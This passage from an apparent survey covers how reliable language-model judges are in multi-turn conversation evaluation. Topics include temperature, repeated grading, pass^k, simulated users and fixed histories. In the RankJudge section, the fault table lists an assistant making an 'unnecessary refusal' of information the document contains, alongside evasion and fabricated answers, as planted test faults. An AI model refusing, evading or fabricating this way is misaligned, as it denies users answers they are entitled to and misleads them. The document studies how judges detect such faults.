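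The results at temperature 3.0 call for caution where many verdicts were unreadable. With explanations, 37% of Qwen's pairwise verdicts had no usable format, yet the paper reports an agreement with people of 0.53. Its formula counts unreadable verdicts as disagreements. If the figure follows that formula, the readable verdicts matched people about 84% of the time, up from about 61% at temperature 0.01. Such an improvement is hard to believe, so the reported figure may leave out some of the unreadable verdicts.

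Li and colleagues recommend high temperatures when a judge needs to reason more deeply, citing examples of longer and more varied explanations. Their agreement figures don't support this advice, since no set-up in the MT-Bench half agreed with people more often at a temperature of 3.0 than at 0.01.

### Noise in the scores and bias in the scores

Three other studies separate the effect of temperature on the spread of repeated scores from its effect on their average. None of them uses conversations.

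Bohacek, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features*, had a judge rate sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. They had a model repeatedly rewrite replies to be more or less sycophantic, which produced seven levels in a known order. To test the judge's stability, they had it score 30 items five times at each of three temperatures. The spread of repeated scores for the same item grew from 0.07 at temperature 0 to 0.59 at 0.5 and 1.01 at 1.0. The correlation between the judge's ranking and the intended one stayed at about 0.88 at all three temperatures, but they calculated it from each item's mean score, and averaging removes much of the added noise. A single score at temperature 1.0 would probably have ranked the replies less accurately.

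Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 judges score 977 Portuguese student essays on a scale from 0 to 1,000, three times each at temperature 0.7. A smaller test with 11 of the judges at temperature 0 showed that 38% to 100% of the variation between repeats came from sampling, depending on the judge. But each judge's average score changed by no more than 9 points between the two temperatures.

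The judges' average scores differed far more, with 219 points between the strictest and the most lenient. Changing the model version also affected scores more than changing the temperature. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the same essays 133 points lower on average than Sonnet 4.5.

*Same Input, Different Scores* (Lau, 2026) compared temperatures 0 and 1 on answers from a company's internal chatbot. Five models each scored the answers ten times for relevance, accuracy and completeness, on a scale from 0 to 1. Average scores were similar at both temperatures, but the effect of temperature on repeatability depended on the model. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the variation almost disappeared at temperature 0. It fell clearly for the two GPT models and only slightly for the two Claude models. Claude Haiku 4.5's completeness scores were slightly less repeatable at temperature 0.

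Haiku's result contrasts with a much larger experiment by Ayyagari, also at temperature 0, in which Haiku 4.5 was the most repeatable of four judges. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of 500 single-turn prompts, two runs disagreed on 0.13% of its pairwise verdicts. One likely reason for the contrast is that a score between 0 and 1 can move slightly when the wording of the explanation changes, while a choice between two answers often stays the same. Ayyagari also notes that the service may have returned some saved results, which would make the judges look more repeatable than they are. A developer therefore can't assume that a judge that was stable in one experiment will be stable with a different prompt and scoring format.

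Models show similar differences in repeatability when they grade essays at temperature 0. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), each of three judge models graded the same Thai bar-exam essays three times. The study reports Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa that works with any number of raters and can treat near misses as partial agreement. Alpha was 0.998 for the Claude judge, 0.945 for Gemini and 0.877 for GPT-5.4 Pro.

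### Repeated grading of conversations

The clearest evidence from conversations comes from *Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025). Three open models each judged 761 pairs of MT-Bench conversations three times, with the same settings each time. At least two people had already compared each pair.

The judges were much less repeatable than most of those described above. Krippendorff's alpha between a judge's own runs was 0.27 for Llama-3.1-70B, 0.51 for a version of DeepSeek-R1 and 0.56 for Qwen3-32B. By convention, 0.8 counts as good. Qwen3-32B, the most repeatable of the judges, gave the same verdict in all three runs for only 61.3% of the pairs. Alpha between the human raters was 0.48, so Qwen3-32B's runs agreed with each other only a little more than different people did.

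Haldar and Hockenmaier's results differ sharply from those of Li and colleagues, whose judges were 96% to 99% consistent in pairwise comparisons on MT-Bench at temperature 1 without explanations. The two experiments used different models and prompts. Haldar and Hockenmaier also followed the original MT-Bench procedure closely, showing the judge both turns of each conversation and asking for an explanation before the verdict. Longer inputs and explanations may make a judge less consistent, but neither study tested this by changing only the length of the conversation.

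Missing context may also reduce repeatability. Ayyagari had Gemini 2.5 Pro rate MT-Bench replies ten times and checked how often two models swapped order on the same item between runs. They swapped 5.4% of the time for first turns and 7.5% for second turns, which the judge graded without the first turn. The other three judges showed a similar gap. Second turns might also be harder to grade for other reasons, so a proper test would grade them with and without the first turn.

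*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) tested Jev, a model that returns the probability that a reply meets a criterion. Jev graded 59 combinations of reply and criterion from HealthBench, a set of health conversations, five times, along with a larger set called RiceChem. About 3% of the RiceChem verdicts changed at least once. The only verdicts that changed in either set were uncertain ones, with average probabilities between 0.4 and 0.6. Luna, a language model also used as a judge in the study, gave the same result in two runs on 71 of 82 items (87%).

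### Why averages are stable when verdicts are not

Repeated grading confirms the pattern described earlier, in which a benchmark's average stays stable while individual scores change. In *ListQA*, Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran (2026) tested models on 9,045 questions that call for a list of facts. A judge compares each item in the model's list with the matching item in the correct list, and these comparisons determine the answer's score, from 0 to 1. They repeated the scoring five times at temperature 0.7. The scores of 10% to 14% of the answers changed between runs, but no model's average varied by more than 0.0017.

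*MTMCS-Bench* (2026), which tests models in multi-turn dialogues about images, shows the same pattern. The judge scored the same dialogues three times for awareness of safety problems and for helpfulness. For most models, the standard deviation of the average score was very small, but that is a poor measure of how often the verdict on a particular dialogue changed.

The σ/√n formula from earlier shows why averages are so stable. If errors on different replies are independent, Yagubyan's standard deviation of 0.6 points for one rating falls to 0.6/√5 = 0.27 for the mean of a five-turn conversation and 0.6/√400 = 0.03 for the mean of 80 such conversations. A developer can therefore trust the benchmark average to within about a tenth of a point but still be unsure whether one conversation deserves a 7 or a 7.5.

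Yagubyan warns that a benchmark of 100 comparisons would contain about 14 "incorrect" outcomes per run, enough to reverse close rankings. "Incorrect" here means different from the judge's usual verdict, and these outcomes do not all favor the same model. If verdicts are independent choices between two answers and flip at the average rates for the stable and unstable tasks, the number of wins out of 100 would have a standard deviation of only about 3. A model that wins 55 comparisons on average would then lose its lead in roughly one run in 15.

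Whether the ranking changes depends on how close the models' scores are. Ayyagari had four judges compare ten models with a fixed baseline ten times at temperature 0. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge, the verdict changed at least once in 12.5% of the comparisons on Arena-Hard, and any two runs disagreed on 4.9% of them. But the top one, top three and top five contained the same models in every run. On AlpacaEval 2, another single-turn benchmark, two Llama models with win rates of 39.6% and 39.3% swapped places in four of the ten runs.

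Claude Sonnet 4.5 had almost the same flip rate on Arena-Hard, 5.2%, but the top three models in its ranking changed in more than half of the comparisons between runs. Haiku 4.5's verdicts almost never changed, yet its top five changed in at least 36% of the comparisons. Two models were so close around fifth place that a single changed verdict could determine which ranked higher. The flip rate alone therefore doesn't show whether a ranking is stable.

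Repeating the grading also doesn't measure the uncertainty that comes from the choice of prompts. With Gemini as the judge, Ayyagari could not reliably separate six of the nine pairs of neighboring models on Arena-Hard. The number was still six after Ayyagari removed the judge's random variation from the calculation. Most of the uncertainty came from the limited number of prompts.

Dalerci, Michael and colleagues (2026) had the judge repeat its grading ten times in *MÖVE*, a benchmark for German public administration. The models' average scores varied little between repeats compared with the full range across models, but the variation was about as large as the gaps between models next to each other in the ranking. A developer can use such a benchmark to decide which group of models to consider, but a one-place difference in the ranking means little.

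Regrading can change who passes, just as it can reorder close rankings. In *Automated Grading of Handwritten Assessments with Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), Gemini 3.8 Flash graded 435 geometry exams four times, using 28 yes-or-no criteria. The overall result was the same in all four runs for 412 students (94.7%), while the other 23 passed in some runs and failed in others. The researchers credit the yes-or-no criteria for the high repeatability, but all four runs used that format, so they don't show whether another would have done worse. Adding up many criteria also lets errors cancel, and a small change in the total can only affect the results of students near the pass mark. If one bad reply fails a whole conversation, however, a single grading error can change the result.

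### One grading at zero or the average of many

At temperature 0, a judge reports its most probable score and discards the other probabilities. Suppose that it gives a reply the following probabilities: 0.40 for a score of 7, 0.35 for 8 and 0.25 for 9. At temperature 0 the reply gets 7, although there is a 60% probability that the score should be higher according to the same judge. The mean of the distribution is

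0.40 × 7 + 0.35 × 8 + 0.25 × 9 = 7.85

Suppose a second reply has probabilities of 0.40 for a score of 7, 0.35 for 6 and 0.25 for 5. It also gets 7 at temperature 0, but its mean score is 6.15. The table compares four ways of getting one score, assuming enough samples at temperature 1 that chance variation is negligible.

| Method | First reply | Second reply |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One grading at temperature 0 | 7 | 7 |
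| Most common of many sampled scores | 7 | 7 |
| Median of many sampled scores | 8 | 6 |
| Mean of many sampled scores | 7.85 | 6.15 |

Majority voting doesn't distinguish the two replies any better than temperature 0, because it also ends up with the most probable score. The mean score uses all the probabilities and is less sensitive to small changes in them.

G-Eval, a grading method from 2023, uses a probability-weighted score of this kind:

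score = Σ (probability of score s) × s

An evaluator who can see the judge's token probabilities can calculate its mean score for a text from a single grading. Otherwise, the evaluator can estimate the mean by grading the text repeatedly and averaging the scores. According to Haldar and Hockenmaier, G-Eval sampled GPT-4 20 times at temperature 1 for this purpose. If eight of the 20 scores were 7, seven were 8 and five were 9, the estimate would be 7.85. Estimates from fewer gradings are less precise. In this example, the standard deviation of the mean is 0.35 with five gradings and 0.18 with 20.

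The mean of sampled scores also depends on the temperature. At temperature 0.5, the first reply's three probabilities become about 0.46, 0.36 and 0.18, and the mean drops to 7.72. Studies that average several gradings therefore need to report both the temperature and the number of samples.

These examples show only that the mean contains more information. It is a better score only if it matches human judgment more closely. *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) compared a single grading, made without random sampling, to combinations of five sampled gradings. In all 12 comparisons, across different judges and grading instructions, the correlation with human scores was 0.02 to 0.07 higher for the mean of the five than for the single grading. The mean also did better than the median and the majority vote.

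Haldar and Hockenmaier found that voting helped in a task with only two possible verdicts, where the judge decides whether a summary is consistent with the original article. The table gives balanced accuracy, which is the average of the accuracy on consistent summaries and the accuracy on inconsistent ones.

| Judge | One sampled run (average) | Majority of three runs | No random sampling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
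| Llama 3.1 | 59.1% | 61.4% | 58.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 69.8% | 72.3% | 69.3% |
| Qwen 3 | 79.4% | 80.6% | 79.2% |

Haldar and Hockenmaier have only weak evidence for their conclusion that turning off sampling hurts performance. The loss compared with an average sampled run was 0.2 to 0.7 percentage points, which for all three judges was no larger than the standard deviation between sampled runs. The gain from voting was clearer, at 1.2 to 2.5 points over a single sampled run. These results suggest that one grading at temperature 0 is about as accurate as one sampled grading, and that combining several sampled gradings is somewhat more accurate than either.

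Using the token probabilities requires no extra gradings, but it works less well after the judge has written an explanation. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) found that the mean of the score probabilities consistently did better than the most probable score. After writing an explanation, however, a judge often gives nearly all the probability to one score. If it has just written that a reply is accurate but much too short, it may give 7 a probability of 97%, and the mean will also be close to 7. A second explanation might emphasize accuracy and lead to an 8. Sampling several complete gradings can capture this variation, which the token probabilities from the first grading miss.

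In that study's tests of separate ratings on RewardBench, a benchmark of human-preferred and rejected replies, leaving out the explanation improved the results by an average of 6.5 percentage points with the mean score and 1.4 points with the most probable score. These results don't come from long conversations. An explanation can still help a developer understand why a conversation failed.

*JudgeMoE* (Liu, James and colleagues, 2026) combines the score distributions of several judges, using a small trained program to decide how much weight each judge gets on each example. On the original ten combinations of judge and dataset, this raised the average rank correlation by 0.079 compared with giving the judges equal weight. Over 16 combinations, it did better than the strongest single judge in 12, with an average gain of 0.039. Using the whole distribution usually worked better than using only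 the top score, but the best way of combining judges depended on the task.

When the scores will be averaged over a benchmark, a developer will often gain more by grading additional conversations than by regrading the same ones, as the variance formula showed. Repeated gradings are more useful when a decision depends on one conversation, especially if the first few verdicts disagree.

Grading the same text repeatedly doesn't reduce a judge's bias. In Sunkavalli's essay study, repeated scores from the same judge had a standard deviation of about 43 points out of 1,000, averaged across the judges. Averaging three gradings reduces this to about 25, and averaging ten reduces it to about 14, but the 219-point difference between the strictest and most lenient judges stays the same.

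## Experiments that run the conversation again

In a live evaluation, the text changes from run to run, so the results can vary even if the judge always gives the same text the same score. Suppose an assistant remembers the nut allergy in 70% of its conversations about the dinner, and a perfect judge passes exactly those conversations. If a developer runs this scenario twice, the two verdicts differ with a probability of 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 42%. This variation is the term G in the variance formula above, and extra gradings don't reduce it.

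Small early differences grow because every message responds to the ones before it. In one run, the assistant might first ask how many guests are coming, and the user gives a number. In another, it might start by proposing a menu, and the user objects to the fish. After that, the two conversations may have no messages in common, so it makes little sense to compare the scores for reply 4 across the two runs. The developer can still compare outcomes, such as whether the final menu is safe for all the guests.

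### What a fixed history removes and hides

Evaluators can reduce this variation by writing part of the conversation in advance.

| Design | Written in advance | Can differ between runs | Hidden from the evaluator |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed history | All earlier messages and replies | The last reply | How the model copes with its own earlier mistakes |
| Fixed user messages | The user's messages | Every reply | How a user would react to different replies |
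| Live conversation | A scenario for the simulated user | Every message and reply | How real people would behave |

A fixed history can also help the model under test, for example if a prepared reply mentions the allergy that the model would have forgotten. If only the user's messages are fixed, they may not fit the model's new replies, as when the user says "The second one sounds good" but the assistant made only one suggestion.

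### A task spread over several turns

In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Philippe Laban and colleagues measured how much live conversations vary. They took 600 instructions from existing tests and split each into pieces. One math problem asks how long Jay needs to make 60 snowballs if he can build 20 an hour but 2 melt every 15 minutes. In the split version, the user first asks how long before Jay is ready for the snowball fight, then gives the rate, the target and the melting in later messages, with at most one piece per message.

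GPT-4o-mini plays the user. It has all the pieces, chooses the one that fits best at each turn and rewords it to suit the conversation. A program scores each attempted answer, and the conversation ends when an answer is correct or no pieces are left. The assistant is not told that more information is coming. The researchers checked several hundred conversations by hand and found errors by the simulated user or other automatic components in under 5% of them, and errors that hurt the assistant in under 2%.

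Fifteen models attempted the instructions ten times in each of three versions: the original message, a single message listing all the pieces, and the split conversation. The table shows the scores of GPT-4.1, one of the strongest models in the test.

| Task | How the program scores the answer | Original message | Split conversation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Python code | Runs tests | 96.6 | 72.6 |
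| Database query | Runs the query | 93.0 | 46.0 |
| Calls to software tools | Compares with the correct call | 94.7 | 62.9 |
| Math | Compares the final number | 91.7 | 70.7 |
| Describing a table | Measures word overlap with a reference | 54.6 | 28.6 |
| Summary of documents | Uses a language model as judge | 26.5 | 13.3 |

Only the summary task used a judge, so noise in a judge's scores can explain very little of the result. (A language model did extract the answers from the replies.)

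Across all models and tasks, scores were 39% lower in the split conversation than with the original message. When a single message listed the pieces, scores were about 95% of the original, which rules out the rewording as the main cause. The models often attempted a full answer too early, guessed the missing details and then relied on those guesses. The two models that reason at length before answering lost about as much as the others.

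The paper also describes the drop as 35% and as a fall from 90% to 65%. Its results table supports the 39% figure, which is an average of relative losses. The 90% can't be an average over the six tasks, because no model averages more than about 78% across them, even with the original message. Command A's score for describing tables rose from 27.7 to 27.9, a small exception to the paper's statement that every model did worse on every task.

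In a smaller experiment with 31 instructions, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini became much less reliable even when the information was split across only two messages. Repeating all the earlier information in every user message helped only partly. On the four tasks with right-or-wrong answers, it raised GPT-4o's score from 59.1 to 65.3, compared with 93.0 for the original message.

### Separating ability from unreliability

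Laban and colleagues calculated two measures from the ten scores for each instruction:

aptitude = 90th percentile of the scores

unreliability = 90th percentile − 10th percentile

Aptitude estimates how well a model does in a good run, and unreliability is the gap between a good run and a bad one. In the split conversations, aptitude was 16% lower on average than with the original message, and unreliability was 112% higher. The average gap between good and bad runs of the same instruction was about 50 points.

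These measures are coarse for tasks with right-or-wrong answers. With ten runs and the usual way of interpolating percentiles, a model that solves an instruction anywhere from two to eight times gets the same scores, 100 for both aptitude and unreliability.

Aptitude and unreliability distinguish two situations that can produce the same average. A model might average 60% because it always solves 60% of the instructions and never solves the rest. Its aptitude is 60 and its unreliability is 0. Another model might solve each instruction in six runs out of ten, which makes both figures 100. The split conversations moved the models towards the second pattern, so a failed run is often weak evidence that the same model would fail again.

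### Temperature zero for the assistant and the user

The main experiment ran at temperature 1. In a smaller test, the researchers lowered the temperature of the assistant, the simulated user or both. The table shows the unreliability with the assistant at temperature 1 and then at 0.

| Version | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original message | 16.0 → 6.8 | 17.8 → 2.8 |
| Split conversation, user at 1 | 49.8 → 51.0 | 41.0 → 31.8 |
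| Split conversation, user at 0 | 38.5 → 30.5 | 35.8 → 29.7 |

Setting the temperature to zero removed most of the variation when the assistant wrote only one reply. In the split conversations, unreliability stayed around 30 even with both models at zero. On right-or-wrong tasks with ten runs each, a value of 30 means at least 30% of the instructions succeeded in some runs and failed in others.

The rounding differences described earlier probably cause this. A changed token often doesn't affect the answer in a single reply, but in a conversation it can change the simulated user's next message and everything that follows.

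The individual figures are noisy. The paper states that lowering the assistant's temperature did not help GPT-4o-mini at any user temperature, but the table shows that unreliability fell from 38.5 to 30.5 when the user's temperature was zero. When the user's temperature was 0.5, unreliability rose from 31.7 to 40.5. The test is good evidence that live conversations still vary a lot at temperature zero, but it doesn't establish exactly how much.

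### Newer models

Most of the models in the 2025 experiment are now old. In *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison at temperature 0 with 627 instructions and five models, including two recent ones. Every model still did worse in the split conversations. The average loss was 13.7 points for GPT-5.6 Luna, 16.4 for Grok 4.5, 19.3 for GPT-4o, 21.1 for DeepSeek V3.2 and 22.4 for Qwen3-14B. Grok 4.5 scored highest with the full instruction, but GPT-5.6 Luna lost fewer points.

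GPT-4o appears in both studies. It lost about 28 points in the original results and less in the rerun, but the two experiments used different settings, so the smaller loss doesn't show that the original study overstated the problem. The rerun confirms only the drop in average scores, because it did not repeat each conversation to measure unreliability.

Some models avoid most of this loss. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) tested systems that look up documents before answering. Most remained less accurate and less reliable when the question was spread over a conversation, but at least one model kept nearly all of its single-turn performance. *Found in Conversation* (2026) trained five models to wait for the necessary information before answering, which largely closed the gap. According to the paper, the original test sets have only about 100 instructions per task, too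 few to estimate the recovery precisely.

### Succeeding every time

A shop that uses an assistant to handle returns needs it to work for every customer. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) therefore introduced pass^k, the chance that all k runs of the same task succeed. If runs are independent and each has an 80% chance of success, the chance that all five of five runs succeed is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. The similarly named pass@k is the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds, which is 99.97% for the same five runs.

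In τ-bench, the assistant serves a simulated customer of an online shop or an airline and can look up and change records in a database. In one task, the customer wants to return a water bottle and know how much the refund will be. After the conversation, a program checks whether the database matches the one correct final state and whether the replies contain the required information, such as the refund of $54.04. The benchmark uses no judge, so the variation between runs comes from the conversation. The assistant ran at temperature 0 and the simulated customer at temperature 1.

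GPT-4o succeeded in 61.2% of runs on the shop tasks, but its pass^8 was below 25%. If it had a 61.2% chance of success on every task, pass^8 would be 2%, so it must have been dependable on some tasks and much less so on others. Because success rates can vary between tasks, a benchmark's average alone is not enough to calculate pass^k. With an average of 80%, pass^5 is 33% if the model succeeds 80% of the time on every task, but 80% if it always succeeds on four-fifths of the tasks and always fails on the rest.

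To estimate pass^k, an evaluator runs each task n times, counts the successes c and averages this fraction over the tasks:

(number of ways to choose k of the c successes) / (number of ways to choose k of the n runs)

With 8 successes in 10 runs and k = 5, the result is 56/252, or 22%. Calculating 0.8⁵ from the observed rate gives 33%, but that shortcut is too high on average, because overestimating the success rate raises its fifth power by more than an equal underestimate lowers it. Both methods assume that one run doesn't affect the next, as *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out. For example, if the first run cancels an order and nobody restores the database, the second run is a different task.

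The GPT-4o result is now mainly of historical interest. Princeton HAL's *Benchmark* page lists 24 of the 50 original airline tasks as having known problems, such as wrong answer keys or contradictory rules. According to systems-analysis.ru's *Τ bench*, the maintainers released corrected tasks in March 2026 and marked the original version as outdated. On the airline tasks without known problems, the top agent in Princeton HAL's *Consistency on τ-bench (airline, clean)* is 83.1% accurate and has an outcome consistency of 0.77. More accurate agents aren't always more consistent. An agent with 32.1% accuracy scores 0.69 for consistency, while one with 80.8% scores 0.65.

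Newer models still score lower when they have to succeed in every run. On the development tasks of CAR-bench, another benchmark for agents, Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 67% of single runs and had a pass^3 of 58%. GPT-5.2 succeeded in slightly more single runs, 68%, but had a pass^3 of only 53%. *SEATauBench* (2026) divides pass^3 by the single-run rate to separate consistency from ability. For these CAR-bench results, that ratio is 0.87 for Opus 4.6 and 0.78 for GPT-5.2.

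*One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) ran agents 20 times on each of 507 business-workflow tasks. Kimi-K3 solved 93.9% of the tasks at least once, but its pass^20, the estimated chance of succeeding in all 20 runs of a task, was 17.6%. GPT-6 Astra ranked fifth in single runs, with 58.3%, but second on pass^20, with 46.9% to Claude Opus 5's 47.5%. Astra evidently succeeds very consistently on many of the tasks, because if its success rate were 58.3% on every task, 20 independent successes would be practically impossible. These pass^20 figures are plug-in estimates, which normally means raising each task's observed success rate to the 20th power. A task with 19 successes then still counts for 36%, so the figures are higher than the share of tasks that succeeded in all 20 runs.

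### Removing the assistant's earlier replies

A fixed history usually contains replies by a different model from the one under test. Whether this matters depends on how much a model relies on the earlier replies. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (Huang, Choshen and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 350 real conversations of 5 to 10 turns. Four models answered the users' later messages with the full history and with several shortened versions. GPT-5 compared the answers for quality and for how well they stayed on topic. One of the authors checked 80 judgments and agreed with GPT-5 on quality in 74 of them.

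Replacing each earlier reply with a one-sentence summary worked about as well as the full history, or better, for three of the four models on quality and for all four on staying on topic. Keeping only the last exchange did so for the same number of models on each measure. Removing all the assistant's replies but keeping the user's messages lowered quality modestly, and removing the whole history lowered it a lot. So little history was enough partly because 36.4% of the later messages made sense on their own.

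A model's earlier replies can also make its later answers worse. In one conversation, a user asked for code for one method of plotting data and later for a different method. The model carried over a setting from the first method and introduced a bug, but its code was correct when its earlier reply was left out of the history. A model judge found such carry-over in about 14% of GPT-5.2's answers. It found none in the most common categories after Huang and colleagues replaced the earlier replies with unrelated text of the same length. That result is weaker evidence than it seems, because an error can't carry over from a reply that is no longer there, and some of the errors might have disappeared if GPT-5.2 had answered again with the same history.

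GPT-5.2 once described the unrelated text as "garbage" in its own earlier replies and apologized for it. A model under test may likewise treat the replies in a fixed history as its own, even though another model or a person wrote them.

The result can depend on which model wrote the assistant replies in the history. In the main experiment, the history contained the original replies, mostly by GPT-4 models or other leading assistants of the time. In a variation, it contained the tested model's own replies. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B and GPT-OSS-20B scored better with the full history than without the assistant replies when other models had written those replies, but worse when they had written the replies themselves. The reversal may be small, since the paper elsewhere describes the results with the original history as roughly tied for both models. The judge also received a different prompt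 in the variation, which may account for part of the reversal.

The pattern fits the MT-Bench-101 result for ChatGLM3-6B. A fixed history written by a stronger model tests whether the model being graded can continue good work. It can overestimate how well that model would do when the earlier replies are its own.

Li and colleagues tested how a model's earlier replies affect its final answer in 2,973 of their split conversations. They kept the recorded user messages, replaced every earlier assistant reply with "Acknowledged" and had the model write its final answer again. The average score rose slightly, from 0.550 to 0.577, because large changes in both directions mostly canceled out. On tasks with right-or-wrong answers, 51% of the failures became successes and 15% of the successes became failures. Scores rose by 22 points for calls to software tools and fell by 13 points for code, where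 the earlier replies often contain work that the model needs.

Some of those changes would have happened without any editing, because the model wrote a new final answer. To measure how stable such effects are, Li and colleagues took 60 conversations already tested by replacing single replies. For each conversation, they chose the replacement with the largest effect and ran it twice more at temperature 0. Only 43 of the 60 replacements had the same kind of effect (better, worse or none) in all three runs. Chance is more likely to have enlarged the largest effects, so other replacements may be more stable. Even so, an evaluator should repeat the test before blaming a failure on one reply.

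### Simulated users compared with people

Scores in live evaluations depend on the simulated user as well as the model under test. *UserProxyBench* (2026) changed only the simulated user, and the same GPT-5.5 agent's average success ranged from 64.4% to 79.6%. In *Lost in Simulation* (2026), using Claude Sonnet 4.5 instead of Sonnet 3.7 as the user changed a GPT-4o agent's success rate by nearly 9 points. These gaps are as large as many differences between competing models, so scores from evaluations with different simulated users aren't comparable.

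*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) makes the most direct comparison with people. The researchers recruited 451 participants to play the customers in all 165 original τ-bench tasks, about three people per task, and had 31 simulated users do the same. The agent, which was always GPT-5.2, succeeded in 63.6% of the conversations with people and in up to 77.8% of those with simulated users. Most general-purpose models playing customers made the task easier for the agent than people did.

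The simulated users were more cooperative than people. 1% of GPT-4o's messages were short, compared with 29% of people's, and 49% were polite, compared with 15% of people's. Simulated customers often gave their name, email address and order number all at once, whereas a person might write only that they need help with a return. The simulated customers also complained less when something went wrong.

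Part of the 14-point gap may instead arise because the participants were following a script and τ-bench accepts only one final state of the database. A person who forgot a detail or settled for a different item could be satisfied with a conversation that τ-bench counted as a failure. Consistent with this, of the conversations that τ-bench marked as failures, participants judged 70.6% successful. They also judged a third of the passing conversations unsuccessful or only partly successful. The gap therefore shows that scores depend on who plays the user, but it doesn't isolate how much simulated users inflate an agent's score.

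Zhou and colleagues also grouped the tasks by difficulty and averaged the differences in success rate between simulated users and people. GPT-4o came closest among the main simulators, with an average difference of 9.6 points, only slightly more than the 8.1 points between different groups of people. Other simulators differed from people by as much as 22 points. *Lost in Simulation* found a difference of 15.1 points for participants in the United States.

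A simulated user can produce a realistic success rate without behaving realistically. The agent had lower success rates with the four models trained to imitate users than with people, which Zhou and colleagues attribute to the models' trouble following the script. In one part of *UserProxyBench*, the agent succeeded 94.7% of the time with each of two simulated users, although one scored 0.474 for faithfulness to its role and the other 0.737. The most common fault was revealing information too early, which barely changed the agent's average success. Departing from the assigned goal was rarer but lowered success by about 52 points.

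A model that is a better assistant isn't necessarily better at simulating users, and telling it to act more like a person may not help. When Zhou and colleagues gave GPT-5-mini a prompt based on their findings, some of its behavior became more realistic, but its overall similarity to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100. The test covered only 50 tasks. But in SimulatorArena, the 2025 benchmark mentioned earlier, giving simulated users a profile of the person they were playing brought the results closer to human evaluations.

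None of these studies shows how often the choice of simulated user changes which agent ranks first. If a cooperative user adds 10 points to every agent's score, the ranking stays the same. But an agent that is bad at asking for missing information gains more from a user who volunteers everything, and it could overtake a better one. Zhou and colleagues recommend comparing agents broadly with simulated users, then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to check whether the ranking holds.

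## Tests with planted faults and changed presentation

Repeated runs show how much results vary, but not whether the judge is right. Researchers can test that by planting a fault in a known place, so they know the correct verdict in advance. They can also change something that shouldn't matter, such as the order of two conversations, and check whether the verdict stays the same.

### One faulty reply in one of two conversations

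Tang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *RankJudge*, built pairs of conversations in which exactly one reply is faulty. (This is a different group from the Tang and colleagues who made MTDEval.) Both conversations in a pair discuss the same document, which is a machine-learning paper, a text on biomedical research or a company's annual report. There are seven types of fault:

| Fault | What the assistant does | Pairs in the final set |
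| --- | --- | --- |
| Unnecessary refusal | Claims not to know something that the document states | 140 |
| Evasion | Sounds informative but avoids the actual question | 108 |
| Fabricated answer | Invents an answer that the document doesn't contain | 104 |
| No clarification | Picks one reading of an ambiguous question without asking | 103 |
| Self-contradiction | Contradicts its own earlier, correct statement | 88 |
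| Instruction forgetting | Breaks a rule that the user set early on | 79 |
| Disorganized | Gives the right facts but buries the main point | 30 |

GPT-5.5 planned each turn and then wrote the conversation. The faulty reply had to match the others in tone and length. For the better conversation, GPT-5.5 wrote a separate one in which the assistant faces the same kind of difficulty and handles it well. For example, if the fault is a fabricated answer, the user in the better conversation also asks about something the document doesn't cover, and the assistant admits that it doesn't know. If the better conversation were a copy with the fault removed, a judge could find the fault just by looking for the difference.

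GPT-5.5 also checked the pairs, this time with the intended answer in its prompt. It rejected a pair if the plan made no sense, if the fault was missing or not the only one, or if the document didn't support some other claim. Of 1,200 pairs, 821 passed. Tang and colleagues then dropped 118 pairs on which all the judges succeeded or all failed, since these don't help rank the judges. They labeled 120 of the remaining 703 by hand and removed 17 as ambiguous or mislabeled. Labeling problems were most common among the hardest pairs, so they also removed the 34 hardest.

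This cleaning probably also removed some real faults that judges miss. The final cut removed 23 of the 126 remaining pairs about missing clarification, but none about unnecessary refusal. The success rates on the final 652 pairs therefore don't show how often judges detect faults in general.

### Naming the winner, the round and the fault

A judge gets credit only if it names the better conversation, the round with the faulty reply and the type of fault. In a three-round conversation, random guessing would succeed about 2.4% of the time (1/2 × 1/3 × 1/7), compared with 50% if the judge only had to name the better conversation.

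Tang and colleagues gave every judge and every pair an Elo rating on the same scale. The probability that a judge gets a pair completely right is

p = 1 / (1 + 10^((pair's rating − judge's rating) / 400))

The 21 judges' ratings range from 762 to 1959. The table shows six of the judges, with the probabilities that the formula gives for a pair with the median rating in each of three kinds. The median is 849 for refusals, 1475 for disorganized replies and 1525 for missing clarification.

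| Judge | Rating | Unnecessary refusal | Disorganized | No clarification |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1959 | over 99% | 94% | 92% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1867 | over 99% | 91% | 88% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1706 | 99% | 79% | 74% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1510 | 98% | 55% | 48% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 1307 | 93% | 28% | 22% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 762 | 38% | 2% | 1% |

Fabricated answers have the same median rating as refusals. Tang and colleagues explain that refusals stand out and that a judge can check fabrications against the document. A reply that should have asked for clarification reads like a normal answer, so the judge has to notice that the question had more than one meaning. The user's behavior, such as being skeptical or jumping between topics, had little effect on difficulty.

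Weak judges tend to overuse the label "evasion". The weakest applied it 41.6 percentage points too often, while Gemini 3.1 Pro used every label within 2 points of its true share. These judges date from May 2026 or earlier, and stronger models have come out since.

### The right winner for the wrong reason

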